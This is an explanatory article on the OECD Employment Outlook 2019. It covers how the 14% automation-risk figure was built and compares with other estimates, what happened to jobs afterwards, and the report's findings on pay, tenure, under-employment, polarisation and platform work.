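# OECD Employment Outlook 2019: The Future of Work

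## What is the report, and why did it not expect a jobless future?

The *OECD Employment Outlook 2019: The Future of Work* is a book-length study of how new technology, global trade and ageing populations are affecting jobs, mainly in richer countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries that publishes data and policy advice. It has 38 members today, according to its *Members and partners* page, and their ambassadors sit on the council that directs its work.

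The staff of the OECD's Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs write an Employment Outlook every year, usually combining a general assessment of labour markets with several chapters on particular questions. The whole 2019 edition is about the future of work. The OECD (2017) had announced this edition in a brochure on the directorate's projects, as the end point of a Future of Work Initiative that would include two years of workshops and policy briefs on technology, globalisation and ageing.

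Andrea Bassanini and Stijn Broecke edited the volume (OECD, 2019). Delegates from member governments contributed, but the judgements about each country are the OECD staff's and may differ from its government's. Chapter 1 is an overview. Chapter 2, by Paolo Falco, covers the forces changing work and contains most of the argument about the number of jobs. Chapter 3 has new evidence on job stability, access to well-paid work and under-employment, which means working fewer hours than one wants. The other four chapters cover policy on labour law, collective bargaining (group negotiation between workers and employers, usually through a union), adult learning and social protection.

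The OECD launched the report at the German labour ministry in Berlin on 25 April 2019. The ministry's draft programme, BMAS (2019), listed a press conference and panels of union officials, employers and academics. Angel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, presented the report with the German labour minister, Hubertus Heil. "The OECD Employment Outlook does not envisage a jobless future," Gurría said at the launch, according to a press release republished by iMOVE, a German training body, as *Rapid action needed for people to meet challenges of changing world* (2019). He then spoke of the major challenges that the OECD did foresee.

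### The three megatrends

The OECD uses "megatrends" to mean the long-run forces behind the change: technological progress, globalisation and population ageing. Falco quantified each one in chapter 2, the OECD's *The future of work*. Orders of industrial robots rose fivefold between 2001 and 2017. Consumers in foreign markets sustained an average of 42% of business-sector jobs in OECD countries in 2014. The old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 people of working age (20 to 64), rose from 20 in 1980 to 28 in 2015. It is projected to reach 53 in 2050, according to the booklet of highlights, OECD (2019).

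These forces also affect one another, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Technology and trade have historically advanced together. Ageing can speed up automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that the countries with the most rapidly ageing populations were also among the fastest to adopt industrial robots, plausibly because employers who cannot replace retiring workers buy machines. Older populations also spend less on durable goods such as cars and more on services such as health care, so ageing changes the mix of jobs as well as the supply of workers.

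### The record so far

People have long feared that machines would take all the work. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in the early 1930s, and in 1961 President Kennedy set up an Office of Automation and Manpower because keeping everyone employed looked like the great domestic problem of the decade. The OECD's first answer to these fears was that the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, had risen over recent decades in most OECD countries, with the United States as the notable exception. Far more people wanted work over this period, and employers' demand for labour grew roughly in step. Across the OECD, the share of women in the labour force rose from 54% in 1983 to 64% in 2017, and in Spain and Ireland it rose from under 40% to over 65%.

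All this happened while computers and robots spread and whole industries shrank. In the OECD editorial, Stefano Scarpetta, the directorate's head, wrote that manufacturing employment fell by 20% over two decades while service employment grew by 27%. Falco also cited a review of 14 multi-country statistical studies of trade and economic performance, which found no negative effect of trade on the overall number of jobs.

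A rising employment rate shows that new jobs made up for any that technology destroyed, but not that technology created them. Past job growth also does not guarantee that the next wave of machines will have the same effect as earlier ones, and Falco took seriously the argument that change is now faster and reaches more occupations. The case against a jobless future therefore also needs to explain how new jobs would replace lost ones.

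### How technology can create jobs

Falco explained the mechanism in Box 2.1, drawing on work by several labour economists. Nobody in that debate denies that machines displace people, but the claim is that displacement also leads to other changes that create work, through four channels.

In the first channel, new jobs appear in the industry that automates. A machine lets each worker produce more, so each unit costs less to make. If competition forces firms to pass the saving on, the price falls and customers buy more. Whether the industry ends up with more workers or fewer depends on how much more customers buy.

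Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day, or 1,000 metres in all. Each earns 100 a day, and wages are the only cost, so a metre sells for 10. If a better loom doubles each weaver's output to 20 metres, the price drops to 5.

- If customers now want 3,000 metres a day, the mills need 150 weavers. The industry has automated and hired 50 people.
- If customers want 2,000 metres, the mills still need exactly 100.
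- If customers want only 1,500 metres, 75 weavers can make it all, and 25 lose their jobs.

The loom is the same in every case, but demand has a different price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2018) derived the general rule in *AI and Jobs*. Employment L equals the quantity demanded D(p) divided by output per worker A, and in a competitive market the price p is the wage divided by A. A 1% rise in output per worker therefore changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity, so automation adds jobs in the industry when ε is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1.

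Falco's historical evidence for this channel also comes from James Bessen, of Boston University's law school. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry kept hiring. The hiring did not last. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth is expensive, people buy little more than a first set of clothes, and every price cut brings in new buyers and new uses, such as curtains. Once nearly everyone has all the cloth they want, a further price cut sells hardly any more of it. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) concluded that today's technologies may likewise make some industries grow and others decline, with disruptive moves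 for workers even without mass unemployment.

The rule applies when a machine makes workers more productive, but not when it replaces them entirely, because extra demand for the product then creates no demand for workers. In 2018 Bessen thought complete replacement was rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation could explain the disappearance of only one, the elevator operator. Bessen limited the argument to the following 10 or 20 years, partly because artificial intelligence might later replace many more occupations entirely.

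The second channel works through other industries. In the weavers' bad case, where sales reach only 1,500 metres, customers' daily spending on cloth falls from 10,000 to 7,500. If they spend the 2,500 they save on things that other people make at the same wage, it pays for 25 jobs, as many as the mills cut. The match is exact only because the example leaves out profits, savings and the cost of the loom. In the good case, customers spend 15,000 on cloth, and unless their incomes grow, they have 5,000 less to spend elsewhere. Falco's real-world example was the large supermarket chain, whose low prices left shoppers with more to spend on other things.

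The third channel benefits firms further down the supply chain. A shirtmaker who pays less for cloth can cut the price of shirts, sell more of them and take on staff. Falco gave the example of bulk suppliers that use technology to make transport, packaging and stock-keeping cheaper for the businesses that buy from them.

The last channel is the creation of new occupations, such as social media managers or teachers who blend classroom and computer-based lessons. These jobs can support others nearby. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each additional job in a high-tech company brings five more jobs outside high-tech in the same community.

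These channels don't ensure that the weaver gets the new job. Falco said explicitly that the new work often appears in other places and that workers displaced by machines may be unable to get it.

### An available machine is not yet a machine in use

The OECD rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology by itself determines how a society and its labour market develop. It therefore did not assume that firms install whatever engineers invent. Falco attached this caveat to every estimate of automation risk, including the OECD's own, which put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation and another 32% at risk of significant change. Such estimates describe what machines could do, and several things can keep employers from using them that way.

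The first obstacle to automation is cost. Firms have little reason to buy a robot if a person can do the same job for less, and countries with low labour costs have automated more slowly. Falco cited Boston Consulting Group projections that advanced robots would cut labour costs by 18% in China and by more than 5% in Russia and Brazil by 2025, but would bring no near-term gain in India or Indonesia. Small firms may be unable to afford the investment even where it would be profitable.

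Safety, medical and ethical standards, as well as product and labour regulation, can also keep a technology out of a country. Earlier OECD work had found that union membership and legal protection against dismissal affect how much technology erodes middle-skilled jobs.

Automation also depends on what people will accept. In Eurobarometer surveys, which poll the public across the European Union, most respondents were happy to see robots in factories and space exploration, but attitudes to robots in health care and education were much more negative. A hospital or school that automated against the wishes of patients or parents would have trouble even if the machines worked well.

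None of these barriers is permanent. The same factors can also speed up adoption as robots get cheaper, wages rise, and a shortage of young workers pushes employers towards machines. Falco argued only that a new technology need not become widespread, and that where it does spread, employers may use it to help workers rather than replace them. That leaves room for policy, hence the overview chapter's title, "The future of work is in our hands".

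### What the OECD left open

Falco called a substantial fall in employment "unlikely" but conceded that experts disagree about how fast technology may replace work in the coming decades. The advice was therefore to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning around one forecast.

A firmer reservation concerned particular places and trades, since a town can lose many jobs even when total national employment is stable. Falco cited an American study of competition from Chinese imports by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. In local labour markets more exposed to those imports, manufacturing employment fell by 4.5% and the employment rate dropped by 0.8 percentage points, relative to less exposed ones. Such losses come quickly and in clusters, and local hiring takes a long time to make up for them. Automation risk also varies by region. It tends to be lowest in capital-city regions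 and higher in outlying regions with older manufacturing industries. A factory worker who loses a job at 50 may have well over a decade of working life left and few employers nearby.

Counting jobs also ignores differences in hours and contracts. Someone who works ten hours a week but wants forty counts as employed, and under-employment had been rising. The OECD defines standard employment as a full-time, open-ended job with a single employer, and classes temporary, part-time and self-employed work as non-standard. Non-standard work is not necessarily bad, since the category includes both well-paid self-employed consultants and couriers who wait for an app to offer the next delivery.

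Falco therefore separated non-standard work in general from the "new forms of work" that people usually have in mind when they worry about the future. These include platform work, in which an app or website matches customers with workers, and very short temporary contracts. They also include on-call and zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no hours or leave them unpredictable, and own-account work, meaning self-employment without employees. Labour law and social protection tend to cover these arrangements less well, often because existing legislation was not designed for them. Ordinary part-time and temporary jobs mostly fall outside the group, since they now carry broadly the same rights as permanent full-time jobs. Most jobs across the OECD were still standard employment, and the OECD expected it to remain the most common form.

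The OECD's main warning was that jobs could get worse and gaps between workers could widen, including in who gets the good jobs. It held that these risks "loom large" whatever happens to the total number of jobs, and that governments should make them their chief concern.

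## Where does the 14% figure come from, and what has happened to jobs since?

The OECD was calm about the number of jobs in large part because it estimated that 14% of them were at high risk of automation. The best-known estimate at the time, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), was that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. The OECD reused much of their method, including the expert judgements it relied on, so this section explains the 47% figure first.

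### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

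To extend these labels to the whole economy, Frey and Osborne identified three things that are hard to automate, which they called "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They used nine O*NET ratings as proxies for these, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom, packing oranges quickly is in the middle and open-heart surgery is near the top. They then fitted a statistical classifier to the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of computerisation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

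Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would choose to automate.

The main objection was that Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation, although people with the same job title can do very different tasks. One may deal with customers face to face, or decide how to organise the work, while another does neither. The OECD suggested that this might partly explain why the job losses implied by their figures had not yet appeared in the labour market.

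Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn acted on the objection in 2016 by using PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do at work. They estimated 9% for the United States and 6% to 12% across OECD countries, according to *Who is at risk of automation?*, a 2020 master's thesis by Temizel at Delft University of Technology.

### The OECD's version, step by step

The 14% figure comes from *Automation, skills use and training*, a 2018 working paper by the economists Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. Like Arntz and colleagues, they used PIAAC, but they stayed closer to Frey and Osborne's original exercise.

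They reused Frey and Osborne's labels for 70 occupations instead of convening a new panel of experts, and matched those occupations by hand to the international classification of occupations that PIAAC uses. The match was imperfect, and some American occupations had more than one international equivalent.

Next they found ten PIAAC questions that could stand in for the bottlenecks, all about how often a person does something at work. One covers skilled use of the hands or fingers. Two cover problem-solving, one for simple problems that take no more than five minutes and one for complex problems that need at least 30 minutes of thought. The other seven cover dealings with people: teaching, advising, planning others' activities, sharing information, negotiating, influencing and selling.

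PIAAC has no question about caring for others, although care is much of what nurses and social workers do and Frey and Osborne had counted it as a bottleneck to automation. The OECD's *The local impacts of automation in Canada* acknowledges that the estimates may therefore be slightly too high.

The third step was to fit a model, and for this they used Canada alone, because its PIAAC sample was much the largest. It had more than 26,000 people, against about 9,500 in Poland, the runner-up. Each Canadian in a labelled occupation came with that occupation's 1 or 0 and with his or her own answers about tasks. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the answers into a probability between 0 and 1:

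P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀))

Each x is how often the worker does one of the ten tasks. The regression finds the weights (the b's) that best separate workers in occupations labelled 1 from workers in occupations labelled 0. If people in the "safe" occupations do a lot of negotiating, negotiating gets a negative weight, which lowers the probability.

Finally, Nedelkoska and Quintini applied the Canadian weights to the answers of individual workers in 32 countries, most of whom worked in occupations that experts had not labelled. On average, 14% of jobs had an estimated probability of automation of at least 70%, which the OECD calls high risk. Another 32% fell between 50% and 70%, which the OECD calls a risk of significant change.

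This only partly answers the objection to Frey and Osborne, because the task data now describe individual workers but the automatability labels still describe whole occupations. A Canadian who negotiates all day still entered the regression as having an automatable job if the Oxford group had labelled the occupation automatable.

The national figures ranged from about 6% in Norway to 34% in the Slovak Republic. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, a presentation in Brussels, Quintini (2019) compared the other countries with Canada and attributed about 30% of the variation to the mix of industries and the other 70% to people in the same industry reporting different tasks. Some of that 70% presumably reflects real differences in how firms organise work, and some may reflect differences in how people answer surveys.

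Nedelkoska and Quintini's figure for the United States was 10%. This is the fair comparison with Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States, because the 14% is an average over many countries.

### What the 14% counts

The 14% figure is the share of jobs at high risk, not the share that will disappear. An example with seven invented jobs illustrates the difference.

| Invented job | Estimated probability of automation |
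|---|---|
| Clerk who enters invoices all day | 75% |
| Van driver | 65% |
| Shop assistant | 55% |
| Clerk who trains new staff and negotiates with suppliers | 45% |
| Electrician | 40% |
| Nurse | 25% |
| Teacher | 15% |

One of these seven jobs, or 14%, has an automation risk above 70% and so counts as high risk. Two more, or 29%, are at risk of significant change. The two clerks have the same occupation but fall into different risk categories, which could not happen in Frey and Osborne's method because it gives every job in an occupation the same risk.

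Each percentage estimates how likely it is that a job with these tasks belongs with the ones that experts thought machines could do, not how likely the job is to disappear. The percentages add up to 320%, so if they were the odds of each job disappearing, the expected loss would be about three jobs out of seven, far more than 14%. If no employer finds the machines worth buying, no jobs are lost, and the share at high risk is still 14%.

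The high-risk share also depends on the threshold. If the first clerk's estimated risk were 69% instead of 75%, the share would fall from 14% to zero, although the seven jobs would have hardly changed. With millions of real jobs the effect is smoother, but a modest shift in the estimates can still move many people across the threshold.

In the report's foreword, the OECD wrote that 14% of jobs "could disappear" in the next 15 to 20 years. "Could" is fair, but the OECD added the disappearance and the deadline, since the regression behind the figure includes no data on dates or employers. The OECD was more careful in chapter 2, noting that the figures cover only potential job destruction and leave out the jobs that technology creates, which may be more numerous. The foreword's deadline falls between 2034 and 2039, so nobody can yet tell whether it is right.

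### How much depends on the method

Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, argued that most of the gap between 47% and 9% does not come from studying individual tasks. For each of the 100 most common occupations in Austria, they asked 35 experts, from Austrian companies and from machine learning, whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over a significant part of its characteristic tasks within ten years. They then linked the answers to PIAAC data and ran two kinds of model on them.

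One model was a yes-or-no model, like Frey and Osborne's. It used only the occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, and coded each as 1 or 0. Models of this kind tend to push predictions towards 0% or 100%, which leaves a large group of workers above 70%. The other was a fractional model, the type Arntz and colleagues had used. It started from the share of experts who said yes, for example 76% for taxi and van drivers and 42% for shop assistants. Its predictions clustered in the middle, and few workers were above 70%. Both models allowed for different tasks within an occupation, so task variation could not explain why their results differed.

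This argument is a good explanation for the difference between Frey and Osborne's estimate and that of Arntz and colleagues, though Stephany and Lorenz fitted the yes-or-no model to a small sample of 507 people. It explains the OECD's figure less well, because Nedelkoska and Quintini also used yes-or-no labels and still got 10% for the United States. Something besides the type of model must be keeping their estimate low. Perhaps ten survey questions give too little detail to produce many extreme predictions.

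Temizel instead criticised Nedelkoska and Quintini for not reporting how well their model fitted the Canadian data or showing that Canada was the best country to fit it to. Temizel therefore compared country datasets, chose the one on which the model performed best and re-estimated the risk for 33 countries. The estimate was again about 14%, with 10% for the United States, so the choice of Canada seems to have made little difference.

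The age of the data is a harder problem. Most of the PIAAC interviews date from 2012 and the expert labels were published in 2013, so the report's information about both work and machines was already several years old in 2019. The tasks within a job also change. If bank clerks hand their paperwork to software and spend more time advising customers, their jobs become safer by the OECD's logic. The OECD conceded in its Canadian study that its method could not detect such changes, and that its estimates changed over time only because people moved between occupations.

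In Stephany and Lorenz's work, the broad occupational groups still ranked in much the same order after the change of model, with clerical workers at the highest risk and professionals near the lowest. This suggests that we can be more confident about which jobs are riskier than about how many are at risk.

### What happened from 2012 to 2019

In a later OECD study, Georgieff and Milanez checked the estimates against changes in employment in 38 occupational groups across 21 countries, from the year of the PIAAC interviews to just before the pandemic. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises the results.

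Employment grew by 12% on average when every occupation counts equally, and by 8.4% when occupations are weighted by size. The weighted figure ranged from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. Part of this growth was recovery from the financial crisis. But job growth was no slower in countries that had more jobs at risk in 2012, and the crisis doesn't explain this, because the countries it hit hardest were not those with the highest automation risk. Job growth was also no slower in countries that added more robots. The OECD considered this consistent with the job-creation channels it had described in 2019, and found suggestive evidence that productivity had risen faster in countries with more jobs at risk.

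Across occupations, by contrast, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half and by 18% in the safer half. It fell by 13.5% among miscellaneous clerical workers and also declined among printing and handicraft workers and metal and machinery workers, all of them high-risk groups. It rose by 51.3% among information technology professionals. Job tenure also fell slightly more in riskier occupations, by roughly a month over the seven years for every ten percentage points of risk.

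The OECD called its risk estimates good predictors of employment growth, and on average they were, but there were exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with 50.1% of their jobs above the 70% risk threshold, yet their employment grew faster than that of every other group except information technology professionals. Employment of assemblers, also near the top of the risk ranking, grew faster than average too. Kitchens can hire more people if more customers eat out, even when the work is easy to automate in theory.

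The gap between 6% and 18% also can't be attributed to automation alone, because trade, rising education and growing demand for health care would have favoured some of the same occupations. Georgieff and Milanez compared occupations, so they tested whether the estimates ranked occupations correctly by risk, not whether 14% was the right share of jobs at high risk. Their results would have fitted a share of 30% equally well if the occupations had been in the same order.

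### The 27% figure, and a different kind of machine

The OECD Employment Outlook 2023 estimated that occupations at the highest risk of automation made up 27% of employment on average, according to the South China Morning Post. That is nearly double the 14% figure from 2019, but the two figures alone don't show that the risk nearly doubled.

The 14% and 27% figures measure different things, so the difference between them has no meaning. The 27%, from a chart in OECD (2023), is the share of 2019 employment in occupations that use more than 25 of the roughly 100 skills and abilities that experts had assessed as easy to automate. Unlike the 14%, it doesn't rely on a 70% probability threshold or a survey of individual workers' tasks. The approach matches the one that Lassébie and Quintini (2022) describe in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, where AI experts rated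 each skill and O*NET was used to link skills to occupations. The new measure therefore used more recent expert opinion than the old one, but it went back to treating everyone in an occupation alike. An occupation can exceed the 25-skill threshold and still depend on many skills that machines lack.

The more important change by 2023 was in which workers the technology could affect. In Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates, risk fell steadily as pay and education rose. *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), a chapter of the same Outlook, found that AI had made the most progress in non-routine mental work, such as ordering information and spotting patterns quickly. Managers, business professionals, scientists and engineers were therefore the most exposed. Exposure means only that AI can do some of what a worker does, which may replace the worker or make them more productive.

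The evidence up to that point seemed to favour the second outcome. Green reviewed comparisons between countries and between local labour markets and found no statistically significant fall in employment due to AI. Surveys and case studies of firms that had adopted AI also showed few changes in staffing. Over the previous decade, highly skilled workers had gained jobs relative to less skilled workers, despite being more exposed to AI.

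Green considered this tentative. Few firms had adopted AI, and some that had were letting staff numbers shrink as people retired or resigned, a gradual change that takes years to show up in the statistics. The exposure measures also predated ChatGPT and other generative systems, which can write text and hold a conversation.

Those systems are directly relevant to the expert judgements behind the 14%. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following decades. They also thought social intelligence was hard to automate, and cited as evidence that chat programs kept failing to pass for human in an annual competition. Even in the winter of 2017–18, only 36% of Stephany and Lorenz's experts expected algorithms to take over a significant part of a software developer's tasks within ten years, and about 34% expected this for graphic designers.

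The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives a rough idea of how far AI has advanced. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

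That score is not the share of jobs that AI can do, because a freelance project comes with a brief and an end point, while most jobs involve a good deal of work that nobody has written down. But the OECD's model treated complex problem-solving as a sign that a job is hard to automate, based on what a group of researchers in Oxford believed in 2013. New labels from today's experts could change the model's weights and therefore the 14% figure.

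## What did the report find about job quality, inequality and non-standard work?

The evidence on job quality is firmer than the evidence on automation because it describes changes workers had already experienced rather than the possible effects of machines. But most of the comparisons start in 2006 and end in 2016 or 2017, with the financial crisis in between, so nearly every result could reflect a slow recovery rather than a lasting change.

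### Pay

According to the OECD, nominal hourly wages (not adjusted for inflation) in OECD countries grew by an average of 4.8% a year before the crisis, but by 2.1% in the years leading up to the report. Much of the drop reflected lower inflation, and real wage growth slowed by 1 percentage point. Low-paid jobs accounted for much of the slowdown, and pay in part-time jobs in particular fell relative to pay in full-time ones.

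Output per worker also grew much faster than the real median wage in 24 countries from roughly the mid-1990s to 2013. If the two had grown at the same rate, the median worker would have earned 13% more by 2013.

Over about the same period, workers' share of national income fell from around 71.5% to 68%. If it had stayed the same, average pay would have been about 5% higher (71.5 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.05), which explains only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from pay rising faster at the top than in the middle.

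Falco attributed most of the fall in labour's share to technology and a smaller part to globalisation. Cheaper equipment replaces some workers, and a few highly productive "superstar" firms, which spend relatively little of their income on wages, have gained market share. But technology alone can't explain the trend, because labour's share fell by about 8 percentage points in the United States and nearly 6 in Japan, while it held steady or rose in about half of the countries, including France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Household incomes also became more unequal. The richest 10% of adults had 9.4 times the income of the poorest 10%, up from seven times a generation earlier.

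Pay was still the weak point seven years later. OECD (2026) reported record employment of 670 million in May 2026 and an unemployment rate of 4.9%, but real wages in around a third of member countries were lower than five years earlier. The 2019 report had warned about this combination of plentiful jobs and disappointing pay, but the cause looks different. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) points out that the comparison starts in early 2021, just before the post-pandemic surge in inflation. Rising prices are therefore a more obvious cause than robots or trade.

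### Why tenure rose while stability fell

The OECD measured job stability by tenure, the time a person has spent in their current job. Average tenure held steady or rose slightly in most countries between 2006 and 2017, but this could hide a decline in job stability. Older workers have usually been in their jobs for longer, and the workforce was getting older, so average tenure could rise even if it fell among workers of the same age.

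| | 2006 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger staff | 50 people, average tenure 4 years | 40 people, average tenure 3.8 years |
| Older staff | 50 people, average tenure 14 years | 60 people, average tenure 13.3 years |
| Whole firm | 9 years | 9.5 years |

Tenure fell by 5% in both age groups, but the firm's average went up because more of its staff were older. With the 2006 age mix, the 2017 average would have been 8.55 years.

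When the OECD similarly corrected for age, education and gender in 30 countries, it found that tenure had fallen by an average of 4.9%, or about five months. Tenure fell in 19 of the 30 countries, and most sharply among workers who had not finished upper secondary school. The crisis probably masked some of the decline, because it mainly destroyed jobs that people had held only briefly, which raised the average tenure of the remaining workers.

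It is much less clear whether shorter tenure is bad for workers. People may leave because they found a better job or because their employer let them go. Direct moves from one job to another became more common in over half of 27 countries, while moves out of work became rarer in most. The share of workers who lost a job and became unemployed did not change on average. These trends look fairly benign, but the data don't separate people who wanted to move from those whose contracts were about to run out.

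Sweden and Spain show that tenure can be a misleading measure of job security. In Sweden, adjusted tenure fell by more than 17% and workers changed jobs more often, but their risk of involuntary unemployment went down. In Spain, tenure rose and fewer people moved between jobs, but the risk of involuntary unemployment also rose. The five-month fall in tenure that the OECD reports is therefore good evidence that people stayed in jobs for less time, but weak evidence that they were less secure.

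### Under-employment

The report counted people as under-employed if they worked 30 hours a week or less and either wanted more hours or could not find a full-time job. On average across 33 OECD countries and Colombia, about 5.5% of employees and a third of all part-timers were under-employed in 2017. These figures exclude students.

The average had risen by 1.1 percentage points since 2006, but Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain, which the crisis hit especially hard, accounted for most of the increase. Without them, it rose by 0.4 points.

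The OECD nevertheless thought that part of the increase would last. Under-employment was still above its 2006 level in countries that had long since recovered or had barely suffered, such as Australia, France and the United States. It also trended upwards after the OECD adjusted for the business cycle, but the trend became much flatter when the OECD also adjusted for the growth of hospitality, arts and leisure. In hotels and restaurants 12.2% of employees were under-employed, compared with 1.8% in manufacturing. Restaurants need most of their staff at lunch and dinner, so owners prefer short shifts to full days, even when staff want more hours.

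Almost 8% of female employees were under-employed, compared with 3.2% of men. The rate rose by about one percentage point for both, a much larger proportional increase for men. Among men aged 30 to 54 without an upper secondary qualification, it nearly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.1%. Among women of the same age and education, it rose by just over 4 points, one of the largest increases of any group. Under-employed people tend to earn less per hour than similar full-time workers.

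### Middle-skilled jobs and middle-paid jobs

Job polarisation means that the share of middle-skilled jobs falls relative to low-skilled and high-skilled ones. Middle-skilled workers are clerks, craft workers and machine operators, whose routine tasks are comparatively easy to automate or move abroad. Their share of employment fell by just over 5 percentage points on average between 2006 and 2016, and it fell in all 31 countries except Luxembourg.

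The OECD found that the share of middle-paid jobs rose by nearly 2 percentage points, to 60%. It defined these as jobs paying between two-thirds and one and a half times the national median hourly wage.

The overall share of jobs that are middle-paid is M = Σ sⱼmⱼ, where sⱼ is occupation j's share of all jobs and mⱼ is the fraction of its jobs that are middle-paid. M can therefore change because occupations grow or shrink, or because pay within them changes. The shift between occupations (the polarisation effect) lowered M by 0.8 percentage points, while changes in what occupations paid raised it by just over 2.5 points.

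Part of this second effect came from high-skilled jobs that no longer paid high wages. The growth of high-skilled occupations alone would have added 1.3 percentage points to the share of high-paid jobs, but these occupations also became less likely to pay high wages, which subtracted 1.8 points. The report measures pay relative to the median, so the share of middle-paid jobs can stay the same even if everyone's pay stagnates.

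Although the total was stable, people without degrees became more likely to be in low-skilled jobs or out of work. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, the share of working-age women with a mid-level education who held middle-skilled jobs fell from 22.6% to 16.6%, while the share in low-skilled jobs rose from 18.1% to 28.0%. Some of that rise came from women who had previously not been working. Among men with little education, the share without a job rose from 47.1% to 53.3%.

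### Young people without a degree

Young people fared worst. Among workers under 30 with a mid-level education, the probability of being in a low-paid job rose by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2016, and in 2016 38% of them were in one. Young people also became more likely to have no job after leaving education, with the largest increase, 13 percentage points, among young men with little schooling. Under-employment rose for the same groups. Germany and Poland were the only countries where young people without a degree avoided a deterioration on all three measures.

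A degree helped young people get better-paid jobs, but less than it used to. On average across the OECD, 21% of employed young graduates had low-paid jobs and 14.5% had high-paid ones.

The crisis may well have contributed to this, since newcomers are hurt first when firms stop hiring. The OECD responded that most countries had been recovering for years by 2016 and that its main results held after adjusting for the business cycle. It called this adjustment tentative because ten years of data are too few to separate a cycle from a trend. Even if the crisis caused much of the damage, the effects may last, because people who start work in bad times tend to earn less for years.

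### Non-standard work did not grow everywhere

Non-standard work made up over a third of employment in most OECD countries. Some forms of it grew while others declined.

Temporary work rose over the long run in about half of the countries. In several, much of the growth came before 2000, and Falco suggested that governments may have caused it by making temporary contracts easier to use.

Part-time work rose in most countries, and short part-time work, of 20 hours a week or less, rose in around half of the countries with data. Short part-time work reached 21% of employees in the Netherlands but fell in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figures don't distinguish people who want a short week, as some students and parents may, from those who can't get more hours. Contracts without guaranteed hours grew quickly in some places. In the United Kingdom, about 900,000 people,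 nearly 3% of those in work, said they had a zero-hours contract at the end of 2016, 29% more than two years earlier.

Self-employment had been falling for four decades, mainly because there were fewer farmers. Since 2000 it had been stable in most countries but had risen in a few, such as the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Self-employed people who depend on a single client for most of their income are more vulnerable, and their share of the self-employed grew between 2010 and 2015 in around two-thirds of the European countries surveyed.

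### How many people work through platforms?

Falco thought that platform work got more attention than its size deserved. In most studies, platform workers made up between 0.5% and 3% of the labour force. In a survey of 14 European countries, less than 2% of respondents called platform work their main activity, and in the United States platform workers made up 1% of employment in May 2017.

These estimates of platform work were unreliable. Ordinary labour force surveys were not designed to measure it, and the European survey recruited people online, which over-represents those comfortable with technology. Falco therefore considered the European survey's figure an overestimate. An index of vacancies on five large English-language platforms grew by over a third in the year to May 2017 and then levelled off.

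Better data have since confirmed that few workers do platform work. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, used the AIM-WORK survey, which reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries through random mobile numbers. They found that 2.9% of workers had earned any money through a platform in the previous 12 months. Platform work was the main job for about a fifth of them, or roughly 0.6% of all workers.

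The second number is less certain than the first. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, a study by the EU agency for living and working conditions, cites a 2025 survey in which 3% of workers earned most of their income through platforms, about five times as many. Eurofound puts platform work overall at 2% to 5% of EU employment, similar to temporary agency work.

### Flexibility or close control?

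The case for platforms is that they match workers and customers quickly and let people choose when to work. Flexibility was the most common reason European platform workers gave for doing platform work. In countries where much work is informal, platforms may bring people into the formal economy. In Jakarta, one motorcycle-taxi platform automatically enrolled its drivers in a government insurance scheme.

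The case against platform work is that the freedom it offers can be limited. A driver may log on at any hour, but has little real choice if customers only want rides in the evening. Many platforms set the pay rate, give detailed instructions and drop workers who perform badly. Some employers of online freelancers have used software that takes periodic photographs through the worker's webcam. Earnings are uncertain, and on global platforms a worker in a rich country competes with people who can live on far less. In 2019 Falco said that the question had not been settled.

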